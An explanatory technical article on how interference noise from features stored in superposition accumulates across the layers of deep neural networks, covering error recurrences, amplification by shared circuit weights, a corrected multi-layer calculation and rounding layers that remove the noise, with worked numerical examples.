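# How Interference Noise Accumulates and Is Corrected in Deep Networks That Compute in Superposition

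## Features in superposition and the interference between them

Interference noise is the error that arises when an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. The properties then have to share neurons, so the stored value of each one picks up small contributions from the others. In a deep network, these errors pass from one layer to the next. Since about 2024, a small group of researchers has worked out mathematically how fast the errors grow and which kinds of layer remove them. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its weights and internal activity.

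### Layers, features and sparsity

The simplest deep network, a multilayer perceptron, passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. In nearly all the theory, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The outputs of a layer's d neurons form a d-dimensional activation vector, and d is the layer's width.

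A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text is in French. In most of the theory, a feature is either on (1) or off (0). Under the usual hypothesis, each feature has a direction in activation space, given by a vector of length 1, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features that are on. To recover one feature's value, a later layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, called a read-off. The simplest weights are the entries of the feature's own direction vector.

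Superposition means that the number of features, m, exceeds the number of dimensions, d. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. So superposition depends on sparsity, the condition that at most s features are on for any one input, with s much smaller than m.

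Large networks may need superposition because some compute scores for more outputs than they have dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives two examples. The image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) from 4,096 dimensions.

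### Why the directions overlap

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so three features in a plane must overlap. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, which makes the overlap (dot product) of any two −½. If only feature 1 is on, the read-offs for the three features are 1, −½ and −½, where the right answers are 1, 0 and 0. Applying a ReLU to the read-offs corrects these errors because they are negative. But if features 1 and 2 are both on, each reads ½, and if all three are on, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when no feature is on. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart. With five features arranged as a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by about +0.31, and a plain ReLU lets the resulting positive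 errors through.

The number of directions that fit in d dimensions with every overlap below some fixed small size grows exponentially with d. But some overlap is unavoidable when there are more than d directions. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among m directions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d.

Directions picked at random do about as well on average. The squared components of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of the axes, so the average squared component is 1/d. The overlap between two random directions therefore typically has size 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

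### The size of the interference on one read-off

Write f₁, …, f_m for the feature values and φ₁, …, φ_m for their directions. The activation vector is a = f₁φ₁ + … + f_mφ_m, and reading feature i along its own direction gives

φᵢ · a = fᵢ + (the sum of φᵢ · φⱼ over every other feature j that is on).

The first term is the value wanted, and the terms in the brackets are interference. There are at most s of them, each of size about 1/√d and of random sign. Because their signs are random, they mostly cancel, as the steps of a random walk do. Their squares add up instead of their sizes, so the sum has a typical size of √s × 1/√d = √(s/d).

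With d = 10,000 dimensions and s = 20 active features, each overlap is about 0.01, and twenty of them combine to about 0.045. A feature that is off might read as 0.03 or −0.05 and one that is on as 0.96, so a cut-off at ½, about eleven times the typical error, separates them easily. But the worst error grows with the number of features. The largest of n random draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln n) times the typical size, so among a million features, nearly all of them off, the worst error on a given input would be about 0.24. That is still below ½ but no longer negligible.

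The same law holds when small circuits, rather than single features, share a network. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, which packs many small networks into one large one, bases its estimate of one-layer noise on the same two facts, that overlaps are about 1/√d and that the squares of independent errors add. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) estimate the noise from one layer as √(zw/d), where z is the number of small circuits active on an input and w is the width of each.

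This estimate is for typical inputs and assumes that the overlaps are independent. Twenty overlaps of 0.01 with the same sign would add up to 0.2. A width of about s/ε² is enough to keep the typical error below ε, but a guarantee for every allowed input requires a larger width. For a single set of linear read-offs that is never wrong by more than ε, Garg and colleagues (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a width growing as s² log m/ε² is sufficient. They also prove that the nearly quadratic dependence on s is unavoidable when s is small compared with m.

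### Storing features and computing with them

In the bounds just given, m appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its width. A network that computes must also produce new feature values from old ones, for instance the logical AND of two features, which is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. This takes far more neurons than storage does. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network of fixed depth that can be set up to compute any chosen list of m pairwise ANDs needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, whereas storing the m results takes about log m.

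Their proof counts the bits needed to single out one list. There are so many possible lists that this takes about m log m bits of weights, and a layer of width d has only d² weights to hold them. Computing capacity therefore grows roughly as the square of the width. Linsefors and Bushnaq find the same contrast for whole circuits, between exponential capacity for storing features and quadratic capacity for computing with them. The bound applies to a network that must be adjustable to every list in the family. A single fixed function can need far fewer weights, as the construction described below does.

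### When a feature is clean enough to compute with

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, looked for the condition a stored feature must meet for the next layer to use it. The usual test is linear separability, which means that some weighted sum of the activations is higher on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it. This test doesn't require a minimum gap between the two groups. Suppose the inputs are all the points of a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, with feature 1 on where the first coordinate is above 0 and feature 2 on where the second is. Both features are linearly separable, but moving the first coordinate from −0.001 to 0.001 is enough to turn feature 1 on. A layer with given weights can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so its outputs for these two points are nearly the same,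 and no readout can be close to 1 for one and close to 0 for the other.

Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that after one layer the AND of two such features may not even be linearly separable. The square, the example in their proof sketch, does not establish this, because the smaller of the two coordinates is above 0 exactly when both are, and three ReLU neurons can compute it. The example does show that the gap between on and off can be arbitrarily small, so even slight noise can make the two indistinguishable.

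Their replacement is the ε-linear representation. A set of features is ε-linearly represented if each has a read-off, a fixed weighted sum plus a constant, that lies within ε of the feature's true value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. This is stricter than the measure Elhage and colleagues used, the average error after a ReLU had removed the negative interference, because a single bad input is enough to fail. The stricter condition limits the error when features are combined. A neuron that adds the read-offs of two features and has a bias of −1 outputs ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. If each read-off is wrong by less than ε, the neuron's output is wrong by less than 2ε.

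### Every pairwise AND in one layer

A network that uses one neuron per AND is not computing in superposition, and it needs 499,500 neurons to cover every pair of 1,000 features. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, found a way to compute the AND of every pair at once with far fewer neurons. They call this task the universal AND.

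Suppose first that the m features arrive separately, one per input. Each input has weight 1 into each neuron with a small probability p, and weight 0 otherwise, so each neuron receives a random subset of the features. All biases are −1. A neuron therefore outputs one less than the number of its inputs that are on, or 0 if fewer than two are on. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons that receive both features k and l gives a readout of their AND.

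If k and l are both on, each neuron in the group outputs at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron in the group should output 0, and it does unless it also receives another feature that is on. If neither is on, a neuron gives a wrong nonzero output only if it receives at least two other features that are on. Sparsity makes these errors rare, and averaging over the group limits the effect of an error in any one neuron.

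For example, with 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, about 25 neurons receive both features of any given pair, and the layer computes fifty times as many ANDs as it has neurons. When three features are on, the average readout for a pair is about 1.05 if both its members are on, 0.1 if one is, and 0.007 if neither is.

A stray input can only increase a neuron's output, so these errors do not cancel as the overlaps did in the storage estimate, and they grow with s rather than √s. However, p cannot be arbitrarily small, because the group for a pair contains about p²d neurons. Once p falls much below 1/√d, many pairs have no neuron in common and nothing to read. The construction sets p = log² m/√d, which gives every pair a group of about log⁴ m neurons.

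For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues prove that the result is an ε-linear representation of all the ANDs at a width of Õ(1/ε²). The Õ notation leaves out constant factors and powers of logarithms. With the logarithms included, the expression is log⁸ m/ε², and Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. A reader of the original write-up pointed out that for 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula for the probability p gives 2.12, which is greater than 1. The theorem describes what happens as m grows without limit. The averages above come from choosing p by hand, and they carry no guarantee for every pair and every input.

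When the inputs are themselves in superposition, as they must be in any layer but the first, a neuron has to take its features from read-offs. Its weights are then the sum of the directions of all the features in its subset, about mp of them. A feature outside the subset overlaps each of these directions by about 1/√d, and the overlaps add up to a stray input of about √(mp/d). Neurons begin to fire wrongly when mp approaches d. With p near 1/√d, this happens when m reaches about d^1.5, so m features need a width of about m^⅔. Hänni and colleagues give this figure, Õ(m^⅔), in their abstract, although their theorem for inputs in superposition has the smaller Õ(√m).

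Random weights also work. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases ε-linearly represents every pairwise AND of separate inputs. The readout for a pair gives a neuron a positive coefficient if the two features enter it with weights of the same sign, and a negative one if the signs differ. In a small check with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the original write-up found about equally small errors in a fully trained layer and in one whose first weights were frozen at random values. It described this evidence as weak because there was no standard for how small an error should count as success. Since random layers can represent these ANDs, being able to read an AND from a trained network's activations does not show that the network uses it.

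Whatever the weights, the outputs are only approximately 0 and 1. A second layer that computes ANDs of these ANDs receives inputs such as 0.1 and 1.05, and it adds its own interference.

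## How interference noise grows when layers are stacked

The error in a second layer's output comes from the layer's own interference and from errors in its input, which the layer transforms. Shi and colleagues separate these two sources by adding a third term to the read-off. Along with the wanted signal and the interference from other active features, which they call cross-talk, the read-off includes a residual from noise already present in the activation vector. Estimates for a single layer need only the cross-talk, but in a deeper network the residual also matters because it contains the errors of every earlier layer.

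### A recurrence for the error

Let c be the fresh error that each layer adds, and let g be the factor by which a layer multiplies the error it receives. The error after layer l is then

eₗ = c + g · eₗ₋₁.

If the network's input is exact, the first layer has nothing to amplify, and e₁ = c. The second layer gives e₂ = c + gc, the third gives e₃ = c + gc + g²c, and in general

eₗ = c (1 + g + g² + … + gˡ⁻¹).

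When g is below one, the terms shrink and the sum never exceeds c/(1 − g), however deep the network is. When g is exactly one, every layer adds the same amount and the error is cl. When g is above one, the latest term outweighs all the others and the error grows exponentially with depth. With a fresh error of 0.05 per layer, the totals are:

| Amplification factor g | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
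|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.097 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 51 | 52,000 |

An error of ½ is enough to confuse a feature that is on with one that is off, so the large numbers in the last row mean only that the network stopped working some layers earlier.

Adding the errors this way gives the worst case, where they all have the same sign. If they are independent and have random signs, their squares add instead, so eₗ² = c² + g²eₗ₋₁². For g = 1 this gives eₗ = c√l, which is 0.22 after twenty layers instead of 1.0. The threshold is still g = 1, above which the error grows exponentially.

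The factor by which a layer multiplies incoming error can be zero. Adler and Shavit threshold the values between layers, which removes any error that is small enough to begin with. But it is easy to build a circuit with a factor above one by accident. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up to *Circuits in Superposition 2* that tests its theory on a hand-coded network, gives the example of a neuron that copies an on/off value to the next layer by computing ReLU(2x − 1). This maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it maps 0.99 to 0.98, and the next copy is 0.96. The error doubles with each copy until the seventh copy is 0.

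The AND neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) can double the error in its inputs, and a chain of such neurons can double it at every step. Hänni and colleagues add correction layers because the error may grow exponentially when layers are stacked without them.

In both examples the amplification comes from the circuit's own arithmetic, so a designer can avoid it by choosing a different circuit. The theory in *Circuits in Superposition 2* depends on such a choice, because it works only if an active circuit does not enlarge errors relative to its signal. The paper states this condition explicitly, while the original left it unstated. Superposition adds another source of amplification, even when no circuit amplifies errors on its own.

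### Why every read-off adds fresh error

When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of weights can read every feature without picking up some of the others, so the fresh error c cannot be zero. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof, which they present as a standard argument.

Arrange the read-offs in an m × m table M, where the entry in row i and column j is the value that read-off i returns when only feature j is on. Perfect read-offs would give 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Suppose that every read-off does return 1 for its own feature. The entries off the diagonal are then the cross-talk, and the proof shows that their squares cannot all be small:

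- All the information passes through d neurons, so M is the product of an m × d matrix of read-off weights and a d × m matrix of feature directions. Its rank is therefore at most d.
- The diagonal entries are all 1, so the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal) is m.
- For a matrix of rank at most d, the square of the trace is at most d times the sum of all the squared entries. Here that sum must be at least m²/d.
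- The diagonal contributes m to the sum. The remaining m(m − 1) entries must supply at least m²/d − m, which equals m(m − d)/d.

Dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries gives a mean squared cross-talk of at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

The third step is easiest to see when M is symmetric. Its trace is then the sum of its eigenvalues, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of its squared entries is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d, with equality when all the numbers are the same. The general proof uses singular values instead of eigenvalues.

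For three features in a plane, the floor on squared overlap is ¼. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach it exactly, because each pair has an overlap of −½. When the number of features m is much larger than the number of dimensions d, the floor is close to 1/d, which corresponds to a typical cross-talk of about 1/√d per pair.

The formula is the square of the Welch bound on the largest overlap, but the new statement is more general because it limits the average over all pairs and holds for any read-off weights, including weights that differ from the feature's own direction. Making the weights smaller doesn't help, because the signal shrinks along with the cross-talk. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with the three directions in a plane. Scaling down the read-offs by factors of 10, 20 and 20 reduces the largest cross-talk to 0.05, apparently below the floor of 0.5, but restoring each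 read-off to full strength brings it back to exactly 0.5. An ε-linear representation therefore needs an ε of roughly 1/√d or more when m is much larger than d, even if only one feature is ever on at a time.

The floor sets the minimum total cross-talk but not how it is distributed across pairs of features. In an extreme case, a code could divide the features equally among d perpendicular directions, with several features sharing each one. Most pairs would then have no cross-talk, and features with the same direction would be impossible to tell apart, yet the average would equal the floor. An average close to the floor therefore doesn't mean that the arrangement is good.

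Random directions come very close to the floor. In seven random codes that Borobia and colleagues generated, the mean squared cross-talk under the best linear read-offs was at most 0.05% above it. They also measured 40 matrices from released models and tools. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a long list of candidate features, and 16 were output matrices of the MLP layers in one language model. All 40 had more cross-talk than random codes of the same shape, by between about 0.5% and 20%. An estimate that assumes random directions therefore slightly underestimates the cross-talk in these matrices, by at most about 10% in the size of a typical error. The candidate features may not be the ones that the models actually use, so these measurements test the geometry but provide little evidence about the noise in the models' own computations.

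A non-linear step can remove some of the cross-talk afterwards, as a ReLU does for three features in a plane when only one is on. But every neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the floor applies to that sum. When several features or circuits are active, their contributions combine as described for a single layer, to about √(s/d) for features and √(zw/d) for circuits.

### Why shared weights amplify old error

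Linsefors and Bushnaq analyse a large network of width d that contains T small circuits, each w neurons wide. The large network's weight matrix is a sum of T pieces. Each piece reads one circuit's activations from the shared neurons, multiplies them by that circuit's weights and writes the result to the next layer.

On a given input, only z circuits are active, and the activations of all the others should be zero. But the inactive circuits' weights are still in the matrix, so they multiply noise that has spilled over from the active circuits and write the result to neurons that other circuits also use.

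A circuit reads w out of d directions. The noise written by an unrelated circuit points in an effectively random direction, so on average a fraction w/d of its squared length falls within the directions that the first one reads. If the contributions of all T pieces of noise are independent, their squares add up to Tw/d times the squared error of a single piece. The error therefore grows by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer.

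The circuits would need Tw neurons in total if they shared none. If Tw were no larger than d, they would have no reason to share. A network that computes in superposition has Tw greater than d, so without some form of suppression its amplification factor is greater than one, even if each circuit is well behaved on its own.

Noise lies partly in the directions of every circuit, so every circuit's weights act on it, and it grows from layer to layer. The signal does not grow this way because it lies in the directions its own circuit reads, and that circuit's weights pass it on at normal strength.

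The amplification factor arises because the circuits perform different operations. If every circuit only copied its activations, the network could use the identity matrix, which carries activations and noise forward unchanged, so the factor would be one for any number of circuits. But the matrix must apply T different operations to T overlapping sets of directions, so the sum of its squared entries has to be large.

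The estimated rate depends on several assumptions. One is that the circuits' weights are uncorrelated. If many circuits do similar things, their errors can add up systematically and make the worst cases worse. Another is that the circuits sharing neurons with a given circuit change from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq discovered only while writing the code that errors become much larger if a circuit keeps the same neighbours throughout, so they reshuffle which circuits share neurons at each layer.

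The estimate also assumes that every neuron passes noise on, but a ReLU blocks noise when the neuron is off. If half the neurons were off at random, the factor would be divided by √2, which would slow the growth but not stop it in a crowded network. The construction that contains the growth keeps nearly all the neurons of unused circuits off.

### A worked example

Take a network of width d = 10,000 that holds T = 10,000 circuits of width w = 10, with z = 3 of them active on any input. The circuits have 100,000 neurons between them, ten times as many as the network. An active circuit's activation vector has length 1.

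After the first layer the typical error is √(zw/d) = √0.003 ≈ 0.055, or about 5% of the signal, which most circuits could tolerate. Each later layer multiplies the error by the amplification factor, √(Tw/d) = √10 ≈ 3.2, so the next three layers raise it to about 0.17, 0.55 and 1.7. By the fourth layer the noise is larger than the signal, and the circuit's output is useless.

These figures count only the first layer's error as it is amplified. Each later layer also adds its own error. Because these errors are independent, their squares add, which gives totals of 0.18, 0.58 and 1.8. Nearly all of the final error therefore comes from the first layer, so making the later layers more precise would hardly help.

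If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest error among 10,000 circuits is about 4.3 times the typical one. In the second layer, that largest error is already about 0.74.

Extra width helps only slowly. With twice as many neurons, the first error is 0.039 and the factor is 2.2, so the error is just below 1 after five layers and passes it in the sixth. This costs four times as many weights and gains about two layers. More generally, under this estimate the error reaches the size of the signal after about

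1 + ln(d/(zw)) / ln(Tw/d)

layers, which is 3.5 in the example. Since the width appears inside a logarithm, a network a hundred times wider with a hundred times as many circuits, and so equally crowded, would last only about two layers longer. For a network of dozens of layers, the only way to avoid correction at this rate would be to have hardly any superposition, with Tw barely above d.

### The mistake in the first multi-layer calculation

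The first *Circuits in Superposition* post (Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, 2024) missed this growth. It described a network with a residual stream, a running activation vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Each circuit had its own random directions in the stream. Within a layer, each circuit neuron was copied onto a random group of the large network's neurons, so that a few misfiring copies would not matter much.

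The argument went layer by layer. It assumed that the stream holds the correct activations of every circuit plus a small error, and aimed to show that the same is true one layer later. Bushnaq and Mendel considered noise at two points. When neurons read from the stream, they pick up cross-talk from the other active circuits, and the post's estimate of this noise was sound. When the layer writes its results back, some copies of a neuron are wrong because an active circuit has switched them on. The post showed that in a very wide network, there is almost no chance that more than a small fraction of any neuron's copies misfire, and concluded that these output errors could be ignored.

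This is reasonable for a single circuit. But the layer's output weights read off the results of all T circuits, including the inactive ones, and write each result back to the stream. When there are many circuits, their small errors add up to a large one, so the leftover error does not stay small from one layer to the next, as the argument required it to. Bushnaq later traced the fault to these output weights. Reading out each circuit's result separately and adding the results to the stream is very noisy, even though it looks like a natural way to build the network.

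Linda Linsefors found the problem by redoing the calculation. Her figure for the noise in one layer matched the post's, but the noise grew too fast from layer to layer. Bushnaq then suggested a different way of embedding the circuits, and they published the corrected version as *Circuits in Superposition 2* on 30 June 2025. The first post's main conclusion, that capacity grows with the number of weights, still held.

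### Why one layer cannot show the problem

The recurrence explains why the first post could be right about one layer and wrong about several. The first layer has no incoming error, so e₁ = c whatever the value of g. A one-layer experiment can therefore measure the fresh error, but it can't measure amplification unless someone adds an error to the input.

In one layer, the typical error √(zw/d) depends on how many circuits are active but not on the total number of circuits, T. The total first matters in the second layer, where the inactive circuits' weights act on the noise those circuits have picked up.

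The difference is clearest when a single circuit is active. In the first layer, no other circuit interferes with it, so its error is zero. With the sizes in the worked example, its signal adds a typical error of about 0.032 to each of the 9,999 inactive circuits. In the second layer, these errors feed back into the active circuit and raise its error to about 0.1. Measuring only the active circuit after one layer would therefore miss the interference.

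The first layer also has an advantage that later layers lack. In the construction of Linsefors and Bushnaq, the designer chooses how to place the circuits' inputs in the network, so the inputs can arrive with the first set of weights already applied and the first weight matrix can be the identity. A trained network can learn the same shortcut if it controls its own input embedding. Each later layer has to use its inputs in the positions the previous layer gave them.

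Much of the early evidence about computation in superposition comes from networks of this kind. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of its inputs using fewer neurons than features. Shi and colleagues describe a mechanism in which a feature that wrongly excites another feature's output also activates a second neuron that inhibits that output, and a final ReLU removes the negative remainder. This corrects new interference in the output, but because the network computes nothing further with the result, training does not push it to limit inherited noise.

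A network with two or more successive layers in superposition avoids this limitation. Linsefors and Bushnaq also suggest an easier alternative, keeping the one-layer network and adding noise to its inputs to simulate the conditions in a later layer.

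## Rounding layers that restore on/off features

Noise stops growing with depth if some layers multiply the error they receive by a factor below one. On/off features make this possible because each one's correct value is either 0 or 1. A read-off of 0.97 almost certainly stands for 1 and one of −0.04 for 0, so a layer that rounds them to 1 and 0 removes the error.

The response of such a layer has to be flat around 0 and flat again around 1. A ReLU is flat on one side only, but the difference of two ReLUs makes a step:

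step(x) = 3 · ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3 · ReLU(x − ⅔).

The step is 0 up to x = ⅓, rises linearly to 1 at x = ⅔, and stays at 1 after that. Giving each feature its own step would take 2m ReLUs, which is more neurons than there are features, so superposition would save no neurons.

Hänni and colleagues found a way to round m features with a layer whose width is proportional to d, even when m is much larger than d. Their layer rounds sums of features instead of single features. If every feature is 0 or 1, and a neuron adds some of them and subtracts others, the correct total is always a whole number, so the layer can round each total to the nearest whole number without computing which features produced it.

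### How the layer works

The layer receives an activation vector x from which every feature can be read with an error below ε. It then does four things:

1. Read: take the read-off φₖ · x of every feature k, which gives m slightly wrong values.
2. Write: add each value to some of the d neurons and subtract it from others. Each feature uses about √(d/s) random neurons, with a random sign for each.
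3. Round: move each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.
4. Rescale: divide by √(d/s), so that the next layer can recover a feature by adding up the values on its neurons with the signs undone.

The weight from a feature to a neuron is +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2 and 0 otherwise, where p = 1/√(ds). Each feature connects to about pd = √(d/s) neurons, and each neuron receives input from about pm = m/√(ds) features. With d = 10,000 and s = 1, each feature connects to about 100 neurons.

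Suppose a neuron adds features 3 and 15, subtracts feature 8 and has no other inputs. If only feature 8 is on, and the read-offs of features 3, 15 and 8 are 0.02, −0.03 and 0.97, the total is 0.02 − 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.98. The layer rounds this to −1, the value perfect read-offs would give.

Reading multiplies x by an m × d matrix, and writing multiplies the result by a d × m matrix. Since there is no non-linear step between them, the network can use their product, a single d × d matrix. It then never computes the m feature values separately, so no layer has to be wide enough to hold them. With d = 10,000 and m = 100,000, the two original matrices have a billion entries each, while their product has 100 million. However, each neuron adds up the errors of many read-offs before any rounding happens.

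Hänni and colleagues define the rescaling as dividing both the output and the new feature directions by √(d/s), which would shrink the read-off of an active feature to √(s/d). Their proof instead divides each by the fourth root of d/s, which gives the intended value of 1.

### The staircase

To round to the whole numbers from −2 to 2, the layer combines four steps into a staircase:

S(x) = step(x) + step(x − 1) − step(−x) − step(−x − 1).

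Each step takes two ReLUs, so a staircase from −a to a takes 4a ReLUs. Here each neuron's total passes through eight, so the layer has 8d ReLUs, and the next set of weights combines their outputs into d numbers. The theorems still give the width as d, because Õ notation omits the factor of eight.

For each whole number n from −2 to 2, the staircase returns n for every total within ⅓ of n. A total of 1.2 becomes 1, and one of −0.25 becomes 0. Between the flat zones the slope is 3, so 0.4 becomes 0.2 and 0.6 becomes 0.8. The staircase therefore shrinks an error between ⅓ and ½ but doesn't remove it, and if the error is larger than ½, it moves the total towards the wrong whole number. Totals above 2 become 2, and totals below −2 become −2.

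As long as every neuron stays in a flat zone, small changes to the activations do not affect the output. Hänni and colleagues mention activation plateaus in the language model GPT-2 small as weak evidence that trained models also correct errors.

### How much incoming error the layer can remove

A neuron can go wrong because the small errors in its read-offs add up to more than ⅓. Hänni and colleagues call this failure interference. The neuron receives about m/√(ds) read-offs, each with an error smaller than ε. If all the errors pushed in the same direction, a few dozen of them could be enough. The random signs make this very unlikely, because the designer draws them independently of the errors. The errors then add up like the steps of a random walk, to a total of about

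ε · √(m/√(ds)) = ε · √m / (ds)^¼.

For this to stay below ⅓, the incoming error has to satisfy

ε < (ds)^¼ / (3√m),

with a further logarithmic factor to make sure that it holds for every neuron at once. In the formal statement, Theorem 21 of the paper, the limit is d^¼/(√m · s^¼), again with logarithmic factors. That is smaller by a factor of √s than the limit that follows from the sum in the proof. The two agree when s = 1.

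Wider flat zones would help only a little. Steeper rises between them would let the zones extend to nearly ½ on each side of a whole number, which would increase the allowed error by a factor of at most 1.5. The number of features depends on the square of the allowed error, so it would grow by a factor of at most 2.25.

The layer needs its staircase because reading and writing by themselves make errors worse. Without the staircase, a feature's new read-off would average the errors of √(d/s) neurons with random signs. This averaging reduces the error on a single neuron by a factor of (d/s)^¼, which leaves

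ε · √m / (ds)^¼ · (s/d)^¼ = ε · √(m/d).

The amplification factor is then √(m/d), which is greater than one whenever there are more features than neurons. This equals the factor √(Tw/d) that Linsefors and Bushnaq found for circuits that share a network, when each circuit is one neuron wide. A rounding layer therefore first amplifies the noise it is meant to remove, and works only if the amplified noise fits inside the flat zones.

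### When active features share a neuron

The other failure, called collision, can happen even if every read-off is perfect. If three active features write to the same neuron with the same sign, the correct total is 3 or −3, but the staircase cuts it to 2 or −2.

When two active features share a neuron, their total is 2, 0 or −2, and the staircase preserves all three values. Such overlaps are common. Any two features share about p²d = 1/s neurons on average. With d = 10,000 and s = 20, there are 190 pairs of active features, so about ten neurons receive two of them. A single step from 0 to 1 would round many of these neurons to the wrong value.

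Neurons that receive three active features are much rarer. The 20 active features form 1,140 triples, and across all of them the expected number of neurons that receive all three members is about 0.13. The three signs agree a quarter of the time, so roughly one input in thirty has a neuron whose total the staircase cuts. The cut changes a read-off by at most about 0.045.

In general, the expected number of neurons with three or more active features grows as s^1.5/√d. It stays small while s is below d^⅓, about 21.5 at this width, and Hänni and colleagues assume this throughout the proof. A longer staircase would allow more active features, but each neuron would need four more ReLUs for every whole number added on both sides.

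### The error that remains

If neither failure occurs, the rounded totals equal those that perfect read-offs would have produced, so the incoming error is gone. The new read-offs still have an error because the layer has written the features back into superposition along its own random directions.

To read feature k, the next layer undoes the signs on that feature's √(d/s) neurons and adds up the values. Each other active feature shares about 1/s of a neuron with feature k on average, so the s active features together contribute about one stray value of ±1. Dividing by √(d/s) gives an error of about √(s/d). Theorem 21 has the same expression with an extra factor of log d.

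In the recurrence for stacked layers, a rounding layer has an amplification factor g of zero and a fresh error c of about √(s/d). Any incoming error below the limit therefore leads to the same output. With s = 1, the outgoing error is about 1/√d, the floor on cross-talk.

### Why the layer serves about d^1.5 features

A rounding layer only copies its features, so a deep network also needs layers that compute new ones. A logic circuit layer with m gates needs about m particular ANDs, far fewer than the m(m − 1)/2 that the universal AND computes. For any such list of pairs, Hänni and colleagues construct a variant called the targeted AND. When s inputs are on, up to about s² pairs can be on, so the interference on one output is about √(s²/d), or s/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

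For a fixed s, the AND layer passes on an error of about 1/√d, and the rounding layer can remove errors of up to about d^¼/√m. The two can follow each other if

1/√d ≤ d^¼/√m.

Rearranging gives √m ≤ d^¾, and squaring gives m ≤ d^1.5. This matches the limit for the universal AND with inputs in superposition, which needs a width of about m^⅔ for m features.

A more precise AND layer would not raise this figure, because the lower bound on cross-talk and the sum inside each neuron already determine the exponent. Borobia and colleagues derive the same threshold and describe it as a certificate for this one template, which leaves open whether a different design could hold more.

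The required width also depends on s, the number of active features. The limit in Theorem 21 requires a width of about m^⅔ · s^(5/3), and the looser limit from the proof requires m^⅔ · s. The final theorem uses m^⅔ · s², which is enough for both. For a million features, that width is 10,000 · s², ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten active features, it is a million, the same as the number of features.

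### What the Õ leaves out at a width of 10,000

When d = 10,000, s = 1 and the incoming error is 0.01 (1/√d), the formula d^1.5 suggests room for a million features.

Each neuron sums m/100 errors of size 0.01. With m = 100,000, it sums 1,000 errors and its total is off by about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, which is at the very edge of the staircase's flat zone. With m = 1,000,000, it sums 10,000 errors and its total is off by about 1, so the staircase often returns the wrong whole number.

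The table extends the calculation to two smaller values of m, assuming the totals' errors follow a bell curve. The last two columns show how much of the old noise reaches a new read-off, on top of the fresh error of 0.01.

| Features m | Errors summed per neuron | Typical error of a total | Neurons off by more than ⅓ | Old noise per read-off, no staircase | Old noise per read-off, with staircase |
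|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.002% | 0.008 | below 0.0001 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.14 | 1.8% | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 29% | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 74% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With 100,000 features, the typical total is just inside its flat zone, but nearly a third of the neurons have totals outside theirs. The staircase removes almost none of the noise, and the error in the read-offs is three times as large after the layer as before it.

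The proof requires every neuron to be within ⅓ of the right value. Among 10,000 neurons the largest error is about 4.3 times the typical one, so the typical error has to be below 0.078. That allows about 6,000 features, fewer than the number of neurons, which means no superposition at all. For s = 1 and an incoming error of 1/√d, the same reasoning gives a general limit of about

m < d^1.5 / (18 ln d).

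This exceeds d only when the layer has more than about 36,000 neurons. The Õ notation omits the factor 18 ln d, which is about 166 at d = 10,000.

A working network could do somewhat better, because a feature's read-off averages over 100 neurons, so a single neuron that is off by 1 changes it by only 0.01. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a chain of rounding layers keeps the read-off error at about 0.0105 with 20,000 features, but with 30,000 the error more than doubles within three layers. A layer of this width can therefore correct roughly two features per neuron, compared with the hundred that the formula d^1.5 would give.

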